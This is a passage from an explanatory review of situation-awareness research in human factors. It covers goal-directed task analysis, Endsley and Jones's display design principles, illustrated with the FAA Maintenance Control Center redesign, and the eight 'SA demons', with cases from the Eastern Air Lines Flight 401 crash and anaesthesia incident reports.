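An item belongs to Level 2 rather than Level 1 if its value would change with the operator's goal. A car's speed is the same for its driver and for a pedestrian waiting to cross, so it belongs to Level 1 even if somebody has to calculate it from distance and time. Whether the road is safe may differ between them, so it belongs to Level 2. The source of the information doesn't affect its level, so an altitude is at Level 1 whether the operator reads it on a screen or hears it from a colleague.

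This is clearer than a general definition, but some ambiguity remains. In the pedestrian example, the authors first call the car's direction a base measure and later an indicator, which puts it at both Level 1 and Level 2. They also classify an aircraft's vertical direction inconsistently, as a derived measure in their table and an indicator in their text. They tested the rules themselves, on only two small extracts from published analyses. Other analysts would need to use the rules to show whether they improve consistency.

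The rules can also mislead a designer. Endsley and Rodgers put the current distance between aircraft at Level 2, but under the ISO rules it is a derived measure and so belongs to Level 1. If a designer had the system compute only Level 2 items, the controller would have to calculate that distance.

Endsley and Jones are relaxed about borderline cases because they think it matters more to gather all the information people need and understand how they use it. Nasser-Dine and his co-authors object that unclear levels can cause trouble at every stage. Analysts may waste time arguing about them, designers may choose the wrong kind of display, and researchers may misread test results. Wickens makes a similar point about remedies, suggesting better alerts for failures of perception and predictive displays for failures of projection.

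Endsley and Jones have the better argument about design, because a controller who needs the projected separation needs it on the screen whichever SA level it is assigned to. The levels matter more when researchers use them to report results. For example, Endsley classed 72% of SA errors as Level 1, 22% as Level 2 and 6% as Level 3, and such figures depend on where the borders between levels are. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting which questions operators got wrong as well as the totals for each level.

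In a later study in his thesis, Nasser-Dine extends the rules to all of GDTA. After identifying the goals and decisions, the analyst asks experts which projections they need, then works back to the Level 2 and Level 1 information those projections depend on. He used this method to check 15 published studies and found errors or ambiguities in five. He stopped looking for each type of problem once he had an example, so five in 15 is not an estimate of how often GDTA studies contain such problems.

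### Would two analysts agree?

An inconsistent list may come from one careless analyst, so a test of the method's reliability would have to give several analysts the same material and compare their charts. Nobody appears to have published such a test for GDTA. This is a serious gap, because the method has been in use for some 30 years and much of the later design and testing depends on the list.

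Some evidence suggests that people have difficulty with HTA, but it does not measure agreement between analysts either. *Analysing and training task analysis* reports two exploratory studies, one on the problems 17 students had in learning HTA and the other on three ways to train people in it. Human factors specialists in high-risk industries also report that analysts interpret tasks differently and can give designers different but equally valid analyses.

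A test for GDTA would not be especially hard to run. Two analysts could work from the same interview recordings, so that differences between experts would not affect the result. For the levels, researchers could use kappa, a statistic that Dominguez and colleagues recommend for checking whether analysts code interviews consistently. It corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

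Correcting for chance agreement matters for GDTA because most items are usually at Level 1. If two analysts assigned levels at random in the proportions of the docking study (80, 26 and 10), they would agree about 53% of the time. If they actually agreed on 80% of the items, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.57, so the raw percentage would make their coding look much more reliable than it was.

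Kappa would not show whether the analysts had found the same requirements, which matters more to the operator. If each analyst listed 100 requirements and 70 were on both lists, there would be 130 different requirements, only 54% of them shared. A designer working from one list would be missing 30 requirements that the other analyst thought necessary.

Some differences between charts may also reflect real differences between operators. *A situation awareness analysis scheme to identify deficiencies of complex man-machine interactions* (van Doorn, Rusak and Horvath, 2017) distinguishes the information a job can require from the awareness a particular person needs at a particular time, and reports that existing methods did not separate the two. In a trial with nautical traffic management, the awareness required varied considerably with the context and the operator. Two analysts who interviewed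 different people could therefore produce different lists without either being wrong. A reliability test should first compare analysts using shared recordings, then repeat the comparison with separate groups of experts, to show how much of the variation comes from the analysts and how much from the experts.

### Choosing a method

HTA is the better choice when the order of actions matters, as it did with the tugs at Trois-Rivières. It also suits work on procedures, training and error prediction. The critical decision method will produce more useful detail when dangerous events are rare or hard to observe, provided the team can find people who have experienced them. Applied cognitive task analysis is a reasonable option for a team that has only a few hours with each expert and wants to know which parts of the job are hardest.

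GDTA makes the most sense when a new system will support much of an operator's work, or when researchers need a broad set of questions for measuring awareness. Dominguez and colleagues estimate that a full analysis takes about a month, depending on the domain. When time is short, they suggest outlining all the main goals and then filling in only those the new system will support.

A team can use more than one method. Dominguez and colleagues treat the critical decision method and applied cognitive task analysis as ways to gather material, which GDTA then organises. For an air traffic display, analysts could interview controllers about several near-misses and organise what they learn in a GDTA. They could then add a short HTA of the radio exchange so that the new design keeps the read-back.

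## From a list of requirements to a display

A finished GDTA chart can contain well over a hundred requirements. The designer has to decide which belong on the same screen, which the software should work out and which must always be visible. In their second edition, Endsley and Jones begin with eight general principles for these choices. The other 42 principles cover narrower problems such as uncertainty, complexity, alarms, automation and teamwork. The third edition likewise has a chapter of general principles, followed by a chapter on each of these problems.

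The book's case study is the redesign of a Maintenance Control Center (MCC), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) office whose staff looked after the radars, radios and navigation aids that air traffic control depends on. An imaginary MCC specialist can illustrate the principles.

### The eight general principles

The first is to organise information around goals. To get a failed radar back in service, for example, the specialist needs to know what broke, which controllers have lost coverage, whether a storm is heading for the site, who can do the repair and whether the part is in stock. A screen built for that goal shows the answers side by side, so she doesn't have to remember one while she looks for the next. This takes up space because items that serve several goals are repeated, such as the weather, which also belongs on the screen for planning routine maintenance.

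The second principle is to present Level 2 information directly, so that the operator doesn't have to make comparisons mentally. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the displays of conventional nuclear plants as "one sensor - one indicator", which leaves all the comparing to the operator. People also seem to remember comparisons better than figures. *Situation Awareness in Airway Facilities* (Truitt and Ahlstrom, 2000) cites a study by Gronlund and others in which air traffic controllers didn't retain exact values but tended to remember how aircraft compared, such as which one was higher.

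Level 3 projection is harder still, since the operator must combine the present state with its rate of change and imagine the result. Beginners lack the mental model for this, and a busy expert may have no attention to spare. The third principle is therefore to support projection, for instance with a trend line or a predicted path. MCC staff could have used such help. A 1994 job analysis, which Truitt and Ahlstrom summarise, ranked the ability to recognise and deal with short-term trends in equipment readings third among 37 requirements for choosing MCC specialists.

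"Ability to maintain a wide scope of awareness" came fifth in the same ranking. The fourth principle supports this by keeping an overview of all the operator's goals visible while she works on one. It guards against the common failure to look at data already on the display. Forgetting is a smaller problem. Oury and Ritter report in *Building Better Interfaces for Remote Autonomous Systems* that an analysis by Jones and Endsley attributed only 8.4% of errors to it.

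An overview shows only the present state, so it is less useful to someone returning from an interruption, who also needs to know what has changed. St. John, a researcher at Pacific Science & Engineering, treats this as a separate design problem and derives four further principles for detecting changes and recovering awareness.

The fifth and sixth principles both concern changes of goal. Operators usually look for information that serves their current goal, but sometimes something unexpected on the display has to redirect them. The fifth principle is to support both kinds of attention, using goal-based screens for the current goal and the overview for unexpected events. The sixth is to make critical cues prominent, where critical cues are those an experienced person uses to recognize what kind of situation she is in. For example, when one radar is down, a fault in the neighbouring radar becomes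 urgent because controllers could lose all coverage of the area between the two radars. The display should make the second fault stand out, even if the same fault could wait until morning on another day.

The seventh principle is to use people's capacity for parallel processing. It is much easier to look at one panel while listening for a sound than to read two panels at once. Truitt and Ahlstrom point out that an MCC specialist who was talking to a colleague was probably still listening for audible warnings. Designers can therefore move some information from a crowded screen to sound or touch, though two spoken messages at once will interfere with each other.

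Finally, Endsley and Jones advise designers to filter information with care. A filter that hides healthy equipment tidies the screen but also hides equipment that is slowly getting worse. The specialist then learns of the problem only when it crosses a threshold, with no history from which to project what will happen next. It is safer to let her choose what to hide and to keep hidden items in the overview in a reduced form.

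### One temperature reading, shown three ways

Imagine that the air conditioning has failed at an unstaffed radar site. The equipment room is at 31 °C and warming by 3 °C an hour, and the radar will shut down at 35 °C. The display could show this in three ways:

| Type of display | What the specialist sees | What she still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reading | 31 °C | The limit, the margin, the rate of warming and the time left |
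| Reading against its limit | 31 °C, 4 °C below shutdown | The rate of warming and the time left |
| Time to the limit | 31 °C, 4 °C below shutdown, about 80 minutes left | Whether a technician can get there in time |

The software calculates the time left by dividing the margin by the rate of change:

time left = (35 − 31) / 3 = 1.33 hours, or 80 minutes

If the nearest technician is an hour's drive away, the specialist must send him within 20 minutes, or sooner if the repair will take long. The raw reading of 31 °C doesn't show this urgency, and in a mild climate it might look only a little high. Even the third version leaves out the driving time, which comes from a staff list, not the thermometer. A designer who organised the screen around the goal of preventing the shutdown would show both figures together.

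The specialist should still be able to see the original temperature reading. If someone has entered the wrong limit, the margin and the time left will both be wrong, and she can notice this only by comparing them with that reading.

### Missing, old and unreliable data

The figure of 80 minutes is accurate only if the reading is recent, the thermometer works and the room keeps warming at the same rate. Endsley and Jones give principles for showing operators how far they can rely on such figures.

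The display should mark missing data, because people can easily assume that a blank space means nothing is wrong. This was a risk at the MCCs, where, according to Truitt and Ahlstrom, fewer than half of all sites had remote monitoring. On a map that showed only alarms, a site with no sensors would look like a healthy one. The designer could give unmonitored sites a hollow symbol to distinguish them from monitored sites with no faults.

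A display should show how old its data are. If the reading of 31 °C is half an hour old, the room has probably reached 32.5 °C by now, and only 50 minutes are left. A technician with an hour's drive would arrive ten minutes too late. A small "30 min ago" beside the temperature would warn the specialist, but she would have to calculate the remaining time herself. It would be better for the software to update the projection and mark the current temperature as an estimate.

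When sensors are unreliable, the operator needs to know how reliable each one is and what affects its reliability. Suppose two thermometers in the room read 31 °C and 37 °C. Their average, 34 °C, is below the limit, so a display that gave only the average would hide the possibility that the room is already too hot. Showing both readings lets the specialist consider why they differ. She may know that one thermometer hangs directly above a power supply.

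Designers can also make data more prominent the more certain it is, for example by drawing certain data in solid lines and doubtful data in faint or dashed ones. This helps an operator compare items of equal importance, but it can mislead her when the least certain item is also the most dangerous. A possible fire should not be faint just because only one sensor has detected it.

Conclusions that combine several inputs need their own measure of confidence. Suppose a conclusion requires two reports to be true, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be right only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). An operator who sees two fairly reliable inputs may not expect the combination to be noticeably less reliable.

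Confidence in a projection is easiest to understand as a range. If the room could be warming by 2 to 4 °C an hour, the specialist has between 60 and 120 minutes. If she saw only the single figure of 80 minutes, she could reasonably spend a quarter of an hour trying to restart the air conditioning remotely, but the range shows that the technician may need to leave now.

A display can show the same confidence in several ways, and the choice may affect what people do. "Hostile, 90%" and "hostile 90%, friendly 10%" contain the same information if those are the only possibilities, but the second reminds a fighter pilot that he might shoot down an ally. SA Technologies lists among its publications a 1998 paper by Banbury, Endsley and others on how the representation of a system's reliability affects pilots' decisions.

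A later experiment, from outside aviation, shows how much the format can matter. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018), Michael Fernandes and colleagues had people decide when to catch a bus and paid them according to how well they chose. Some participants saw only a predicted arrival time. Others also saw the uncertainty, either in words or as a graph. One type of graph had 50 dots, each standing for an equally likely arrival time, so five dots before ten past eight meant a 10% chance that the bus would come by then. With this graph, participants' decisions were on average worth 97% of the best possible payoff, about five percentage points more than with the single prediction. Their decisions were also more consistent. Written probabilities helped less than the graphs.

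This is good evidence that ordinary people can use information about uncertainty when the format suits them. However, the participants looked at one prediction at a time and had little else to do. A specialist watching dozens of sites could not study 50 dots for each, so she might do better with a simple range on the overview and the full graph on request.

### The redesign of the Maintenance Control Center

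According to the National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997), the FAA's maintenance specialists monitored equipment on site and through centralised maintenance control centres (MCCs). In 2000 there were 42 MCCs, each covering part of the United States. Their specialists watched for faults, controlled some equipment remotely, sent out technicians and kept controllers informed. Endsley and Esin Kiris studied these specialists' situation awareness for the FAA in 1994, and the case study in the book starts from this kind of requirements analysis.

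The analysis revealed three main faults in the existing displays. Specialists had to integrate data from separate systems, some of the information they needed was missing, and they had a poor view of the overall situation. Truitt and Ahlstrom, writing six years later for a different purpose, describe conditions that show what these faults meant in practice.

At the Kansas City centre, a single workstation had two monitoring systems, an event tracker, a weather display and a paging system. A specialist would have had to move between several of these to follow one failure from the first alarm to the completed repair. Equipment, software and procedures also varied between centres.

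Some of the most useful information was missing. Weather affected the equipment more than any other outside factor, but most specialists had no real-time weather data and relied on television. The Weather Channel covered the whole country, so they had to wait for it to show their own region. Many, perhaps most, also lacked an adequate way to track which technicians and spare parts were available.

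As for overall awareness, FAA studies at four centres found that specialists spent only 7 to 11% of their time looking at displays of the current state of the system. Truitt and Ahlstrom warn that these percentages may be too low, since the observers couldn't tell when someone was listening for alarms while doing something else. At 6 of 21 centres that another team visited, specialists did no primary monitoring with the remote system and learned of failures by telephone. The phone calls are stronger evidence, because they mean a controller or technician often knew about a failure before the centre did.

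Truitt and Ahlstrom infer from this that the job was not very dynamic, but they may be confusing the job with its tools. The state of the equipment at the sites presumably changed all the time, whether or not anyone at the centre could see it. A designer who began by watching specialists at work might conclude that live equipment readings were unimportant to them, whereas a GDTA would include the readings because the specialists' goals require them.

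The book's redesign replaces the separate displays with integrated screens that support the specialists' goals and their view of the whole region. For a failed radar, one screen based on the general principles would show the fault, the controllers affected, the weather at the site, the nearest qualified technician and the spare parts. A map of all the sites would stay visible beside it. If a second radar began to overheat, the specialist would see the time left before it shut down and could decide whether to divert the technician.

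New screens could have solved only part of the problem. The FAA team that visited the 21 centres blamed the lack of monitoring partly on poor training and on managers who hadn't assigned the job to anyone. Specialists also doubted that the remote system was accurate, and they didn't always hear when new sites were connected to it. A display that marked coverage and reliability would have helped with the last two causes, but the first two were for management to fix.

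Local knowledge was another difficulty. Specialists knew from experience which sites had unreliable power or were hard to reach in winter, and by one estimate they needed two years of on-the-job training. The FAA was planning to merge the 42 centres into three, where staff might be responsible for sites they had never dealt with. One proposal was to put experienced specialists' knowledge into a database. Truitt and Ahlstrom object that a newcomer would have to know what to search for, and would probably search only after something had failed. Under the general principles, the display could make better use of the database by showing "access road often closed by snow" beside the affected site when snow is forecast, without the specialist having to search for it.

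Nobody appears to have published a test of the MCC redesign. Truitt and Ahlstrom wrote in 2000 that SA "has never been examined" in this work. That overlooks the 1994 study, but it suggests that they knew of no experiment. In November 1998, the FAA evaluated other software for the same workforce by having five specialists work through scripts with an early version of its new infrastructure management system. A similar trial of the redesign would have been feasible. Truitt and Ahlstrom suggest measuring how quickly specialists notice a simulated failure, which could have been done with both the old and the new screens. The case study shows how to apply the principles, but without such a comparison it is not evidence that they work.

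### How much is left to the designer

Two designers could follow all eight principles and still produce very different screens. The principles don't determine the size of the map, whether the time left should be a number or a bar, or which of two goals gets the better position. The US Army Research Institute (ARI) noted a similar problem in a 1980s review of command-and-control displays, writing that it was "not always clear" how general design principles related to operators' critical tasks.

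One reply is that the requirements list makes the principles more specific. "Present Level 2 information directly" is vague by itself, but a designer who reads it alongside an entry such as "margin between room temperature and shutdown limit" knows to calculate that margin and display it. ARI's complaint applies mainly to principles that designers use without such a list.

SA Technologies describes the principles as an addition to traditional design guidance, which covers many of the smaller decisions. Mauro's lecture notes on aviation displays, *Human Factors in Information Displays* (2004), list several of these older principles. Pictorial realism means that a display should resemble what it represents, so a temperature scale should be vertical, with the highest values at the top. Under the principle of the moving part, the pointer should rise as the room gets hotter. The proximity principle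 supports marking the shutdown limit on the same scale. Together, these principles give a designer a fairly definite way to draw "31 °C, 4 °C below shutdown". Oury and Ritter similarly supplement the three levels of SA with guidelines on vision, attention and memory, and apply them in a worked example about a system that looks for water on Mars.

Designers have to settle the remaining choices by trying things out. For projects of 6 to 12 months, Dominguez and colleagues suggest going from a table of decision requirements to design sessions with users, then to storyboards and mock-ups. Reviewers check the mock-ups, partly against a list of known usability rules. If specialists mistake a bar showing the time left for the temperature, the team can easily replace it with a number.

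This is a good practical defence, since no set of principles could specify every screen for cockpits, hospitals and control rooms. But it makes it harder to tell what the principles contribute, because a display that works well may owe some of its success to the interviews, the older guidelines, the rounds of testing or a talented designer.

Designers can also get good results with another method. Klein Associates (1993) redesigned the workstation of weapons directors, who guide fighters from a radar aircraft, using cognitive task analysis, findings from cognitive research and new technology. Seventeen weapons directors then flew simulated missions with both the old and the new interface, and Klein Associates judged the redesign effective. Careful analysis followed by a direct comparison may therefore matter more than any particular list of principles. To test this, researchers could give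 several design teams the same requirements, give only half of the teams Endsley and Jones's principles, and compare how well operators perform with the resulting displays.

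## The eight "SA demons" and how they undermine awareness

Operators can lose track of a situation even when their display presents every item on the requirements list. Endsley and her co-authors call eight common causes of this "SA demons", and designers can use the list of demons to look for weaknesses in a system or prototype. JPT's *Complexity Decreases Situation Awareness, Increases Human Error* summarises a talk in which Endsley explained the demons to the offshore energy industry.

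| SA demon | What happens | Level mainly harmed | Design remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentional tunneling | The operator fixes on one part of the situation and stops scanning the rest | 1 | Keep an overview of all goals visible; make critical cues prominent |
| Requisite memory trap | The system forces the operator to hold too much in working memory | 1 and 2 | Keep the information on the display; show unfinished tasks |
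| Workload, anxiety, fatigue and other stressors | Attention and memory shrink, and the operator decides on too little information | All three, starting with 1 | Reduce mental arithmetic and unnecessary steps |
| Data overload | Data arrive faster, or less well organised, than the operator can take them in | 1 | Integrate the data and organise them around goals |
| Misplaced salience | Colour, movement or noise draws attention to unimportant things | 1 | Reserve strong signals for important information |
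| Complexity creep | Features accumulate until the operator no longer understands the system | 2 and 3 | Leave out unneeded features and modes; keep the logic consistent |
| Errant mental models | The operator interprets correct data with the wrong model | 2 and 3 | Show the current mode clearly; make similar devices work alike |
| Out-of-the-loop syndrome | The operator loses track of an automated process | All three | Keep the operator involved and show what the automation is doing |

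The levels are approximate because each level of awareness depends on the one below it. A pilot who never notices that her altitude is falling cannot understand why or predict what will happen next.

### Attentional tunneling

Operators have to concentrate on one thing at a time, and they usually return to the others soon enough. In attentional tunneling, they don't return, and nothing they are looking at shows what they are missing.

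The best-known example is Eastern Air Lines Flight 401. On the night of 29 December 1972, a nearly new Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami with 176 people on board. When the crew lowered the landing gear, the green light for the nose gear did not come on. They broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades while they looked into the problem. The captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed. This timeline is based on its report, *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973).

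| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:37:08 | The captain tells the second officer to go below the flight deck and check the nose gear by eye |
| 23:37:24 | The aircraft dips and loses 100 feet; the crew take about 30 seconds to correct it |
| 23:38:56 | The captain and first officer begin a two-minute discussion of the light's cover, which has jammed |
| 23:39:32 | Engine power falls, in the first of several reductions, and the aircraft starts to descend |
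| 23:40:38 | A half-second chime signals that the aircraft is 250 feet off its selected altitude; nobody comments |
| 23:41:40 | A controller who has seen a reading of 900 feet asks how things are coming along; the crew ask to turn back |
| 23:42:05 | The first officer says, "We did something to the altitude" |
| 23:42:12 | The aircraft hits the ground |

Ninety-nine people died in the crash and two more died later. The light had failed to come on because both its bulbs had burned out. The altimeters were working, but the crew could not see the ground on the moonless night. The NTSB concluded that the plane crashed because the crew, preoccupied with the light, did not watch their instruments for the last four minutes of the flight.

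The cockpit made this easier to do. According to the FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, the altitude alert normally consisted of a chime and a flashing amber light. Eastern had the light disabled below 2,500 feet, so the only alert was a single short chime, which the NTSB concluded the crew did not hear. Checking the nose gear was also harder than necessary, because the second officer had to look through an optical sight below the flight deck, while the switch for the light that illuminated the gear was on the captain's panel. He reported that it was too dark to see anything. If he had been able to confirm that the gear was down, the crew could have stopped worrying about the bulbs. The NTSB recommended putting a switch beside the sight and making the amber light flash at every altitude.

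The airlines mainly drew a different lesson, that the captain should have assigned someone to fly the aircraft while the others dealt with the fault. The accident helped lead to crew resource management, which trains crews to divide up their work and doesn't depend on the display.

Accidents like this recur. Chou, Madhavan and Funk reviewed 324 accident reports in 1996 and found that crews had mismanaged the priority of their tasks in 23% of them. This category is broader than tunneling, though, since a crew can also neglect an urgent task because they misjudged it.

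*Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) reviews evidence for four conditions that produce tunneling: dealing with a fault, complacency about automation, the position of a head-up display, and compelling 3D displays. Flight 401 probably involved the first two. A head-up display projects flight data onto glass in front of the pilot, who can then read it without looking down. It helps with most tasks, but in simulators pilots have fixated on the symbols and missed things in the scene behind them. *Object-Based Attention and Cognitive Tunneling* (Jarmasz, Herdman and Johannsdottir, 2005) discusses one explanation, that the visual system groups the symbols into a single object and attends to it separately from the world outside. If so, pilots can miss things in the outside scene even when the symbols are in the same line of sight.

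Compelling displays include synthetic vision, which draws a realistic picture of the terrain from a database, sometimes showing the route as a tunnel through the air. An obstacle that isn't in the database may be visible only through the window. In 2009 Wickens and Amy Alexander combined experiments from two NASA centres and the University of Illinois in which pilots met off-normal events, such as something unexpected in their flight path. The pilots missed these events often enough to cause concern, and they missed more when they were attending to a compelling 3D display.

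Results like these are hard to turn into precise rates. A researcher can surprise each pilot only once, because after the first obstacle the pilot starts looking for others. If 4 of 12 pilots miss the first obstacle, the miss rate is 33%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 65%. Pooling studies narrows the interval but mixes different displays and events. Wickens also discusses how far such findings apply to real accidents. Pilots in an experiment may expect something odd to happen, in which case miss rates would be lower in the laboratory than in real flight.

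An operator who is tunneling may ignore even an alarm meant to redirect their attention, as the crew did with the chime. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, call this a paradox for designers. Their solution is to briefly replace the information the operator is fixated on with the neglected message.

### The requisite memory trap

Some systems work only if the operator remembers things that the display doesn't show. At Los Angeles in 1991, a controller left a small aircraft waiting on a runway, forgot about it while dealing with other traffic, and cleared an airliner to land on the same runway.

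Experts are as vulnerable to forgetting as anyone. Dismukes, in *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory*, examined the 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators blamed on crew error. In five of them (19%), a crew's accidental omission of a normal step was pivotal. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 8.4% of errors that Jones and Endsley attributed to forgetting, because Dismukes counts forgotten actions, such as a missed checklist item, while Endsley's category covers forgotten information. A crew may know that the flaps need setting but not think of it at the right moment.

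It can also be hard to tell whether someone forgot a fact or never knew it. Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016), in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, analysed anonymous reports from hospital staff in a German incident database. In one, an anaesthetist took over a patient mid-operation and later replaced an empty infusion bag. The patient's systolic blood pressure shot up to 250 because the new infusion had flushed concentrated adrenaline from the tubing into the vein. Either nobody had told him about the adrenaline or he had forgotten it in the rush.

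In both cases, the remedy is to keep the information where the next person will see it. A coloured label on the tubing would have been enough, and a controller's display could mark a runway as occupied until the aircraft leaves. When an operator might forget an action, the display needs to remind them at the right time.

### Workload, anxiety, fatigue and other stressors

Endsley groups these conditions because they have similar effects. They reduce working memory and make people scan less systematically. People may also stop looking too early and decide after gathering "a few bits" of information, as she puts it in the JPT article. Researchers call this premature closure.

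One of the hospital cases follows this pattern. A patient who needed emergency surgery couldn't describe his medical history. He had an old scar from a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe, which was a warning that inserting a breathing tube might be difficult. The anaesthetist, who later said that he had put himself under pressure, went ahead without calling the hospital that had sent the patient. The tube wouldn't go in, and another doctor eventually had to insert one.

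Too little work can also be harmful. Kennedy (2021) reanalysed data from a NASA flight simulation in which 60 people flew manually, with partial automation or with full automation. They were least likely to miss an unexpected aircraft on the runway when their workload was moderate. A designer who removes as many tasks as possible could therefore make people more likely to miss unexpected events. Endsley says people lose vigilance after about 20 to 30 minutes of monitoring.

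Stress may still cause errors of awareness, even though Schulz and colleagues found in the hospital study that these errors were no more common in emergencies than in routine cases. They could only compare reported incidents. If emergencies produced twice as many incidents of every kind, the share involving poor awareness would stay the same. Only about 42 of the 200 cases were emergencies, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

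Endsley's main remedy for stress is training. People who have practised a fire drill can follow it from long-term memory when stress impairs their working memory. Displays can help by doing calculations for them, but can do little about fatigue from an overlong night shift.

### Complexity creep

Manufacturers add features because each may be useful to someone and buyers prefer a product with 15 to one with 12. Endsley argues that operators then use a small part of the product and often misinterpret what it is doing. The features also interact. A device with three on/off settings has 8 possible states, while one with ten has 1,024. An operator can't learn 1,024 states one by one, so she needs a simple rule for how the settings combine.

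Endsley and Jones therefore advise designers to avoid unnecessary features and keep the logic consistent across modes. Hiding an advanced function in a menu makes the screen tidier but doesn't simplify the machine, and the function may still switch on automatically.

The evidence here is mostly anecdotal. The effect of complexity is hard to isolate because a complicated system often also has more data on its screens and operators who have had too little time to learn it. An experiment could add features to one version of a simulated system while keeping the displays and training the same.

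### Errant mental models and mode errors

An operator with the wrong mental model can read every instrument correctly and still misunderstand the situation, and may explain away data that don't fit. In another of the hospital cases, a doctor inserted a breathing tube and the monitor detected no carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. The staff assumed that an airway was blocked and forced air in harder, which produced small movements on the carbon dioxide curve. A colleague then looked with a bronchoscope, a camera for examining the airways, and found that the tube was in the oesophagus. By then the patient's oxygen level had fallen.

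Mode errors are a common result of errant mental models. They occur when someone takes the right action for one mode of a machine while the machine is in another. Flight 401 seems to have involved both a mode error and attentional tunneling.

The L-1011's autopilot could hold a selected altitude. It also had a mode called control wheel steering, in which it held the aircraft's angle and let the pilot change that angle with light pressure on the control column. A push of 15 or 20 pounds on the column, depending on which of the two autopilots was in use, switched off altitude hold and left the aircraft in control wheel steering. No warning came on, and the autopilot lever stayed where it was. Normally, the only indications were that a light went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from both pilots' panels.

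The NTSB thought the captain might have pushed the column by accident as he turned to speak to the second officer, at about the time of the first dip. Later, one or both pilots reduced power. The NTSB believed they did this on purpose, because the aircraft was flying faster than they wanted. With altitude hold on, the autopilot would have raised the nose to stay at 2,000 feet, but it was in control wheel steering and let the aircraft descend.

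This explanation is an inference from the flight data, and the FAA states that investigators never determined the reason for the descent. But there is good evidence that the pilots had a poor mental model of the autopilot. Eastern's procedures did not allow them to fly in control wheel steering, so they knew it from training but had little experience using it. The NTSB found that other pilots, too, did not know how little force it took to change the aircraft's angle. The feature is a fair example of complexity creep, because pilots were not supposed to use it but could switch it on accidentally with an elbow.

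Altitude hold also switched off at different forces on the aircraft's two autopilots, 15 pounds on one and 20 on the other. A push between those forces could therefore switch it off on the first autopilot while the first officer's panel still showed "ALT". The crew were probably using the other autopilot, so this didn't contribute to the crash. In other circumstances, the mismatch could have misled the first officer even if he had checked his panel.

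A designer can reduce mode errors by announcing every change with a positive signal, since people easily overlook a light that has gone out. Showing the effect of the mode, for example "altitude not held, descending", would help further. The same approach suits hospital equipment. Schulz and colleagues describe intensive-care staff who received a patient with an unfamiliar infusion pump and gave a large dose by mistake. A standard way of operating pumps would have prevented the staff from applying what they knew about one model to another.

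### How often awareness fails at each level

Endsley's taxonomy of SA errors classifies how awareness failed, whichever demon was responsible. A table in the hospital study, *Endsley’s taxonomy of Situation Awareness errors*, lists ten categories:

| Level | Type of error |
|---|---|
| 1 (perception) | Data not available; data hard to detect; failure to monitor; misperception; memory loss |
| 2 (comprehension) | Missing or incomplete mental model; wrong mental model; over-reliance on default values |
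| 3 (projection) | Missing or incomplete mental model; over-projection of current trends |

Analysts have used it to count errors in aviation and medicine. Schulz and colleagues found an error of awareness in 163 of 200 hospital incidents. Their published percentages (38.0, 31.5 and 12.0%) are shares of all 200, so for comparison the table gives them as shares of the 163.

| Study | Material | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
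|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley (1995) | Airline accidents | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Jones and Endsley (1996) | 143 voluntary reports of aviation incidents | 76.3% | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| Schulz and colleagues | 200 voluntary reports from anaesthesia and critical care | 46.6% | 38.7% | 14.7% |

Comprehension and projection fail more often in the hospital reports. Schulz and colleagues suggest that training and staffing are less standardised in hospitals than in airlines. They also point out that a pilot always has an altimeter, while an anaesthetist must decide which measurements to take. Both explanations are plausible, but the difference may partly reflect how the analysts worked.

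When one error led to another, Schulz and colleagues coded only the most basic one. For example, if nobody connected an oxygen monitor and the doctor then failed to realise that the patient lacked oxygen, the case counted as a Level 1 error. This rule favours Level 1 and can hide why the error happened. Flight 401 would count as a failure to monitor, although the crew probably didn't monitor their altitude because they believed the autopilot was holding it, which is a Level 2 error. If the analysts had moved 20 of the 76 hospital cases at Level 1 to Level 2 for such reasons, Level 2 would have become the largest group, with 51%.

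The two experts who read the hospital reports agreed in 90% of cases on whether there had been an error of awareness (kappa 0.69). They agreed on the level of the error in only 66.9% (kappa 0.48), and settled the remaining disagreements by rereading and discussion. The figures for the three levels are therefore less certain than their decimal places suggest.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. An analyst who knows that a patient collapsed can nearly always find something that the doctor should have noticed or foreseen. In one case, a patient's heart rate fell to 20 beats a minute just after surgeons inserted bone cement during a hip replacement. The experts coded this as a failure of projection. Such reactions are a known risk, but the published report contains no sign that the anaesthetist had missed anything at the time. The experts also had to guess what people knew in other cases, and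 their comments often include the word "assumingly".

The reports are also selective. Staff choose which incidents to report and may avoid those that could end in court, and editors remove details to protect people's identities. No one coded a comparison group of uneventful operations. Anaesthetists may overlook just as much in those with no consequences. If so, the fact that 81.5% of incidents involved an error of awareness would be weak evidence about what causes incidents.

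### A useful checklist

The demons come from the theory in Endsley's 1995 paper, which discussed the limits of attention and working memory and the effects of workload, stress, complexity and automation. Most of the demons restate these limits and effects as hazards for a designer to look for. The list is not itself a theory, because it doesn't predict when each demon will occur or how much it will reduce awareness. Nobody could use it to forecast, for instance, whether a tired pilot with a simple display will miss more than a rested one with a complicated display.

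The demons overlap because they are different kinds of thing. Data overload and misplaced salience are usually faults in the display, fatigue is a condition of the operator, and tunneling is something the operator does as a result. Some demons also cause others: stress can cause tunneling, and complexity creep produces errant mental models. Ten flashing messages may be a case of overload, misplaced salience or both. The overlap matters little to a designer looking for faults, who may spot the same one under two headings, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants to know which demon causes the most accidents. Researchers can't determine this from the error counts either, because a category such as "failure to monitor" could result from tunneling, fatigue, overload or being out of the loop.

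Few studies have directly tested whether removing a demon restores awareness. An experiment by Dehais and colleagues comes close. Participants supervised a ground robot that turned back to base because of a low battery while they were still searching. Temporarily replacing the information they were fixated on helped them notice and understand what had happened. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one demon in one fairly simple task.

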